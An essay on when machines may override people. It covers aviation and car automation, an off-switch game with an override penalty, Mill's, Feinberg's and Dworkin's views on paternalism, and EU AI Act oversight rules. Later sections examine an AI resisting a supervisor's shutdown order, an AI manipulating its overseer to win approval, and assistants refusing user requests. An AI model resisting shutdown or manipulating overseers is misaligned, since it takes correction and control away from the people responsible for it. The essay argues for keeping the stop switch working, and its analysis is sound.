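However, a machine cannot make itself safe just by handing over control when it is unsure. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the computers withdrew their protection against stalling, as they should when the data are unreliable. The startled crew raised the nose and stalled the aircraft, which would have kept flying if they had barely touched the controls. All 228 people on board died. The human error rate rises sharply when a machine gives control back without warning, especially to people who have come to rely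 on it.

Five well-known cases are too few to prove a general rule. They are also not a fair sample, because investigators document crashes at length but have little record of the stalls that automation prevented. Researchers can measure the benefit directly only for automatic emergency braking, because there have been enough vehicles both with and without it to compare. That evidence favours overriding drivers in an emergency, at least to prevent collisions with other vehicles.

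### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Engineers gave each of these machines a fixed goal, such as keeping the aircraft from hitting the ground, so none of them has to learn what the human wants. Regulators could check each machine's behaviour against its goal before anyone relied on it. The Air Force could test 1,670 pull-ups because every one had the same purpose. An assistant that handles someone's email, money and medical appointments has no comparable test, because the right action depends on that person's wishes and changes from one case to the next.

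These systems also do not judge the operator's general competence. AEB applies the same conditions to a racing driver and a learner. Auto GCAS takes over when the pilot has not pulled up in time, whether he is unconscious, distracted or reckless. It keeps no record of one dive that would make it defer less on the next flight, so it cannot enter the loop in which one apparent mistake permanently ends deference.

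Some road rules come closer to having the car assess the driver. The EU requires new cars to warn drivers who seem drowsy or inattentive, but the driver remains in charge. A 2021 US law goes further and directs NHTSA to require technology that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit the car's operation. Such a car would have to estimate someone's fitness to drive, so it resembles the case of the toddler in the self-driving car much more than emergency braking does. An error could leave a sober person stranded.

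These machines override their operators, but manufacturers and regulators also have authority over them. Airbus could rewrite its software after Qantas 72, and regulators could ground the 737 MAX, without any resistance from the aircraft. An AI system that overrode its user but still accepted correction from its developers would be similar. There is no precedent among aircraft or cars for a system that also kept its developers from changing it because it judged them mistaken.

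## Whether preventing mistakes justifies taking control from people

Automatic braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, but someone could accept this and still object to machines that override people whenever doing so seems likely to improve the outcome. She may think people are entitled to run their own lives even when they do it badly. This disagreement is about how much control matters apart from its results, so more data on error rates won't settle it. The off-switch game leaves that question out. Both players' only payoff is U, so the human's control has value only through its effect on U.

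### A price on overriding

The simplest way to give control a value of its own is to subtract a fixed cost, k, whenever the robot acts without letting the human decide. The incentive to defer becomes

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U] − k, 0)

If k is smaller than E[U], this is the old incentive plus k. Take the robot with μ = σ = 1 and a human who lapses 20 per cent of the time. Waiting for her is worth 0.85 and acting at once is worth 1, so the original robot overrides her. With the new term, it defers whenever k exceeds 0.15. (The figures for k follow from this formula and do not come from a published paper.)

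| Human's lapse rate | Value of waiting | The robot defers if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a person lapses more than about 93 per cent of the time, the robot will not wait for them at any value of k, because it would do better to shut itself down, which loses nothing.

In the original game, a robot that is certain of U never gains by waiting, because it has nothing left to learn from the human. With the new term, it also values her control, which gives it a reason to defer. In the earlier example, where waiting for a human who errs one time in 20 loses 0.2, the robot now defers if k is above 0.2. If she is rational, any k above zero is enough. Nayebi's deference score has a similar effect, and his example weights amount to a k of 40 in a game where no action is worth more than 1.

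A fixed k protects people less as the stakes rise. If every value in the example were ten times as large, waiting would lose 1.5 and a k of 0.15 would make no difference. Yet people often care most about deciding for themselves when a lot is at stake, as when they choose whether to have an operation. A designer could instead set k to a fraction of the average size of U. Using one tenth would raise the highest lapse rate the robot accepts from 7.1 to 17.1 per cent, whatever the scale of the values.

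The designer also has to decide which overrides k applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an act as paternalistic only if the person affected would prefer not to be treated that way. On that view, k should apply only when the human would have pressed the switch. In the example, she presses it 29.5 per cent of the time, so the robot defers only if k exceeds 0.51. Someone who objects to being bypassed even when the robot does what they would have chosen would apply k to every override.

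The meaning of k matters as well as its size. If k measures how much people dislike being overridden, it is part of U, and researchers could estimate it by asking what people would pay to keep the final say. But if k reflects a right to decide, it does not depend on how much people mind being overridden, so surveys cannot measure it.

### Mill's case against paternalism

Philosophers have long debated whether anyone has a right to take control from people to prevent their mistakes. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), defines paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's freedom of action for reasons that concern only her own good. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), rejected it for competent adults. Under his harm principle, society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. If she risks harming only herself, others may argue or plead with her but may not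 compel her.

Mill's main argument is that outsiders are more likely than a person herself to be mistaken about what is good for her. She cares more about her own welfare than almost anyone else does, and she knows her own feelings and circumstances far better. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit her case. The toll-road car did what Mill feared when it overruled its passenger because of surveys of other people.

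The original off-switch game captures the argument that people know their own interests best, because it compares the human's mistakes with the robot's. The argument would be much weaker if a machine had worked for someone for years and predicted her regrets better than she did. Mill's critics raised a similar difficulty about human advisers. Dworkin quotes the Victorian judge Fitzjames Stephen, who saw no proof that most adults know their own interests so well that compulsion could never help them. He also quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that Mill gave the average person the psychology of a middle-aged man with settled desires.

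Dworkin also finds in Mill the argument that being able to choose is good, however unwise the choice. This is the value that k represents. Dworkin thinks Mill needed this argument because he wanted an absolute ban on paternalism, and comparing mistakes can support only a presumption against it.

But valuing choice can also justify some paternalism. Mill would not enforce a contract in which someone sells herself into slavery, because she would be giving up all her later freedom. Dworkin infers from this that interference may be justified if it preserves a wider range of freedom for the same person. An assistant could use this reasoning to refuse an order to lock its user out of her own accounts permanently.

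Mill also allowed people to prevent accidents. In *On Liberty*, a man starts to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. A bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn the man and then let him go, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill made an exception for children and for people who are delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

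Mill's test is stricter than the rule for emergency overrides in transport, which can let a machine take over when the chance of a crash is one in a thousand. Most automatic braking would still pass the test, since a driver who hits another car also endangers the people in it.

### Choices that are voluntary enough

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned exceptions like Mill's into a general theory. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg distinguished two kinds of paternalism. He accepted soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that are not really voluntary, but rejected hard paternalism, which protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices.

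A choice can be less than fully voluntary because someone forced it, it rests on a factual mistake or faulty reasoning, or the person was too upset or drunk to think clearly. Few choices are perfectly voluntary, so Feinberg asked only that they be "voluntary enough". The standard is higher when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse.

Suppose two people each tell an assistant to delete a folder of photographs. One thinks the folder contains duplicates, while the other knows it holds the only copies and wants to be rid of them after a divorce. If the assistant maximises U and expects both people to regret the deletion equally, it will treat them alike. Feinberg would have it stop the first person and obey the second.

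The assistant cannot tell from behaviour alone which person it is dealing with. But Feinberg also allowed a temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes this position from Feinberg's earlier work. That position supports a brief pause in which the assistant tells the person that no other copies exist and asks whether to continue, which leaves the decision with her.

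On this view, predicted regret is not enough to justify overriding a choice. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, although they know that older smokers usually wish they had never started. If their choice is voluntary enough now, later regret does not make it less voluntary. Overriding such a choice because a machine predicts that the person will be grateful later is therefore hard paternalism, even if the prediction is right.

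Arneson thinks an absolute ban on hard paternalism is a mistake. Making drivers wear seat belts hardly limits their control over their lives, whereas a government that dictates every important choice takes nearly all of it away. Arneson argues that it is fanatical to forbid an interference that is slight enough and prevents a great enough loss. In the model, an absolute ban corresponds to an infinite k, but Arneson's argument supports a finite k that varies with how much of a person's life the interference affects.

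Hard paternalism is difficult to justify in practice, even if one accepts it in principle. Thaddeus Pope, who defends it, requires strong evidence that the interference will protect someone from significant harm and that no less restrictive alternative is preferable. The person must also have little interest in making that particular choice freely, or an irrational attachment to it.

Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and Arneson is unsure how far his ban extends to private conduct. Feinberg allowed a government to tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. An assistant doesn't make laws, and refusing a request is milder than imprisoning someone. But a company that sets one rule for millions of users is more like a legislature than like a friend who interferes.

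### What people would agree to in advance

Dworkin bases his justification of paternalism on consent. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. When they disobey that later order, they act with his earlier consent. Dworkin argues that rational people, knowing their own weaknesses, would similarly accept some limits on their freedom as a kind of insurance. He thinks they would accept limits on decisions that are dangerous and irreversible, that they make under extreme pressure, or that involve risks they do not properly appreciate.

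Dworkin also distinguishes people who fail to act on their own values from people who seem to weigh their values badly. He admits that he neglects to fasten his seat belt even though he agrees with everyone else about the risks. Making him wear it would not impose a value he rejects. It is harder to justify forcing a belt on someone who sincerely finds the inconvenience worse than the danger. Dworkin suspects that such a person's values are inconsistent, but he warns that disputes about what is rational can be disguised disputes about values.

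A machine can seek consent more directly than a government can, by asking each user beforehand. Someone who is easily distracted could tell her assistant to block games until she has finished her tax return, and to ignore her if she changes her mind. The assistant can follow that instruction by refusing to open the games, while still letting her turn it off so that she can correct it if it has misunderstood the arrangement.

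Dworkin puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere. He adapts a maxim from criminal justice to say that it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one to lose her liberty unjustly. If an unjust interference is at least twice as bad as the ruin it might have prevented, then by the earlier formula c/(c + L), an authority could interfere only if it were more than two-thirds sure that someone would otherwise ruin herself. Dworkin also requires the least restrictive means available, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. For an assistant, that would usually mean offering a warning or an undo button before refusing an order.

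### A toddler, a drunk driver and a climber

Mill, Feinberg and Dworkin would all let the car ignore the toddler who wants to switch it off. A toddler lacks the capacity to make the decision, and Dworkin adds that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see they were right. Their agreement explains why the example is so persuasive, and why we can learn little from it about competent adults.

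A drunk driver endangers other people, so stopping her does not require a paternalistic reason. Mill would leave ordinary drunkenness alone, but he would allow special legal restrictions on someone previously convicted of violence while drunk. If she were driving on an empty private track, under Feinberg's theory the car could still refuse to start if she were drunk enough to be temporarily incompetent. Once she was sober, the car would have to let her take the same risk. The difficulty here is judging whether she is incompetent, since a car that mistakes a sober driver for a drunk one takes control from her for no good reason.

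Suppose an experienced climber asks her assistant to book a solo winter trip, and the assistant estimates that the trip is worth −2 to her on average. An assistant that counted only outcomes would refuse. One that also valued her control would book the trip if k were above 2. Mill and Feinberg would let the assistant warn her but not stop her. Dworkin would probably agree, because he holds that people are entitled to take very great risks with their own lives, and that climbing can be central to someone's sense of who she is.

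If an assistant declines to book a trip, the user can still book it herself. An assistant that also cancels her train ticket interferes with her freedom, and needs a much better reason. The difference between refusing and interfering shrinks as people come to depend on a single assistant, because a refusal may then leave them with no practical alternative.

### Steering instead of overriding

An assistant can also change what people do without refusing or overriding anything, by putting one option first, describing another as risky, or making a third tedious to choose. Such "nudges" leave every option open, so a robot penalized by k only for formal overrides can nudge without penalty.

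In the example with a 20 per cent lapse rate, honest waiting is worth 0.85, and acting without the human is worth 1 − k. If the robot could frame its proposal so that she always said yes, it would get the full 1 without the penalty k. Penalising only overrides can therefore encourage a machine to manipulate its overseer. Her approval would also carry no information about U, although she would formally still have the final say.

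*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) objects to nudging because it leaves people less in charge of their own judgements. Someone who wants to escape a nudge has to spend time and attention considering the alternatives. The paper instead proposes assistants that help people examine questions for themselves. This would protect people's control better than nudges do, but it also takes time, and someone who asks for a quick recommendation may not want a discussion. No assistant can be completely neutral either, since it has to present the options in some order.

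Designers face this question more directly when they build AI to improve people's lives as well as to avoid harm. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when such a system may resist a user's stated or short-term preferences for her long-term flourishing, and what should happen if its view of her flourishing contradicts her own. It also asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing, and who is accountable to whom if the system fails or disadvantages certain groups. In the off-switch game, defining flourishing means defining U. If a company defines U, even a perfectly accurate machine may impose the company's values on users.

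*Behavior Latticing* (2026) discusses this problem in relation to DAWN, a system that infers what motivates a user from her interactions and acts on its conclusions. The paper warns that AI systems often sound authoritative, which hides how subjective their judgements are. One remedy it suggests is to let users edit the system's proposals or supply the initial idea. An edit would keep the user in charge and be better evidence of what she wants than a yes or no.

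### Protecting users and overruling supervisors

Unlike the climber, an official who orders an AI system to shut down is making a decision about a machine that affects other people, as part of her job, and her own welfare may not be at stake. If the system refuses because it classifies her order as a mistake, it is not protecting her from herself. Arguments about paternalism therefore do less to resolve this case than people assume when they reason from "the car should ignore the toddler" to "an AI should ignore a mistaken supervisor".

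The main reason to treat a supervisor's shutdown order differently from a user's slip is that the order may be correcting a fault in the machine. Suppose that one AI system in 100 has a serious fault, and that supervisors order 90 per cent of the faulty systems to shut down but mistakenly give the same order to 1 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 systems, 90 faulty and 99 sound ones receive the order, so a system that receives it has a 48 per cent chance of being faulty, however well it judges itself to be working. A user's slips happen as often with a sound machine as with a faulty one, so they are not evidence of a fault, although a faulty machine may also see slips where there are none.

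A well-calibrated system could make this calculation itself and comply without any special rule, but a fault in the system may affect the reasoning it would use. Wrongly refusing to shut down also has longer-lasting consequences than wrongly blocking a user's order, because someone can fix an assistant that blocks an order, while a system that refuses to shut down can keep making the same mistake until someone finds another way to stop it.

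The best argument for overruling people is that their mistakes can harm third parties. An official might mistakenly order the shutdown of a system that dispatches ambulances. The patients never agreed to risk being harmed by her error, and respect for people's choices about their own lives gives her no right to impose that risk on them. If autonomy were the only consideration, overruling her would be easier to justify than overruling the climber. Mill would even let a private person stop someone who was plainly about to commit a crime.

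The illustrative figures can also support resistance. With 99 mistaken shutdown orders for every 90 correct ones, a system that considered only outcomes would resist if a wrongful shutdown did more than about nine-tenths as much harm as leaving a faulty system running. Wrongly shutting down an ambulance dispatch system might do that much harm.

However, third parties also suffer when a faulty system refuses to stop, and they didn't agree to that any more than they agreed to the official's mistake. Other people can overrule a bad official through an appeal, a court or a colleague with the same authority, but they can't overrule a machine that has made itself impossible to stop. Patients can also be protected while keeping the switch working, for example by handing the calls to human dispatchers before the system turns off.

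*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) describes how an AI could respond to a shutdown without resisting it. The paper proposes giving machines an invented belief system called Simulation Theology, which is an eccentric premise, but its rules can be judged separately. An AI would respect a competent person's informed refusal of help, even if the help would save her life. If it judged a shutdown illegitimate, for example because someone without authority had ordered it, the AI could object openly, refuse to take part in any harm, and alert the person at risk or the proper authorities. These steps would help the ambulance patients if somebody reacted in time.

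It is also hard to sort people into users and supervisors. Someone alone at home with a robot is its user, and may be the only person able to stop it if it malfunctions. It is more practical to distinguish orders to act from orders to stop. The robot could question or delay an order to delete photographs, but it would obey the same person's order to stop. Developers' rules follow this pattern when they let a model refuse a task but not resist shutdown.

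### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act has an article on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain systems used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The requirements do not yet apply. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for these systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation.

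The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The organisation using a system assigns people to do this. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the system must enable them to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
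- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The powers to override and stop the system have no exception for an overseer whom the system assesses as mistaken, so they would be very hard to reconcile with a machine that locked its overseer out because of her error rate. But the article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to preserve her control for its own sake. Many of the people at risk will be job applicants, pupils or others who have no access to the stop button.

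That aim depends on overseers using their powers well, which the article cannot guarantee. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns against treating oversight as a panacea, because people do not always judge AI decisions well. People in the permission studies stopped some harmful actions but missed many, so a forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, overstates the case when it says there is no evidence that oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that responsibility for automation bias is divided unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. The requirement to make an overseer aware of automation bias is also modest, because she can know about the bias and still approve whatever appears on her screen.

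The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them wrongly accepts 20 per cent of false matches, and their errors are independent, they both accept only 4 per cent. If each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true matches, together they reject 19 per cent, so the rule deliberately shifts decisions towards not acting. The benefit disappears if both people make the same mistakes. EU or national law can also waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where that law treats the check as disproportionate, although a false match there can lead to someone being detained.

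The stop button must halt the system in a safe state, which is the article's main protection for people whom a mistaken shutdown could harm. A provider for the ambulance service would have to work out beforehand where calls go when the system stops. The official could then make her mistake without cutting patients off from help, and the system would have much less reason to resist her.
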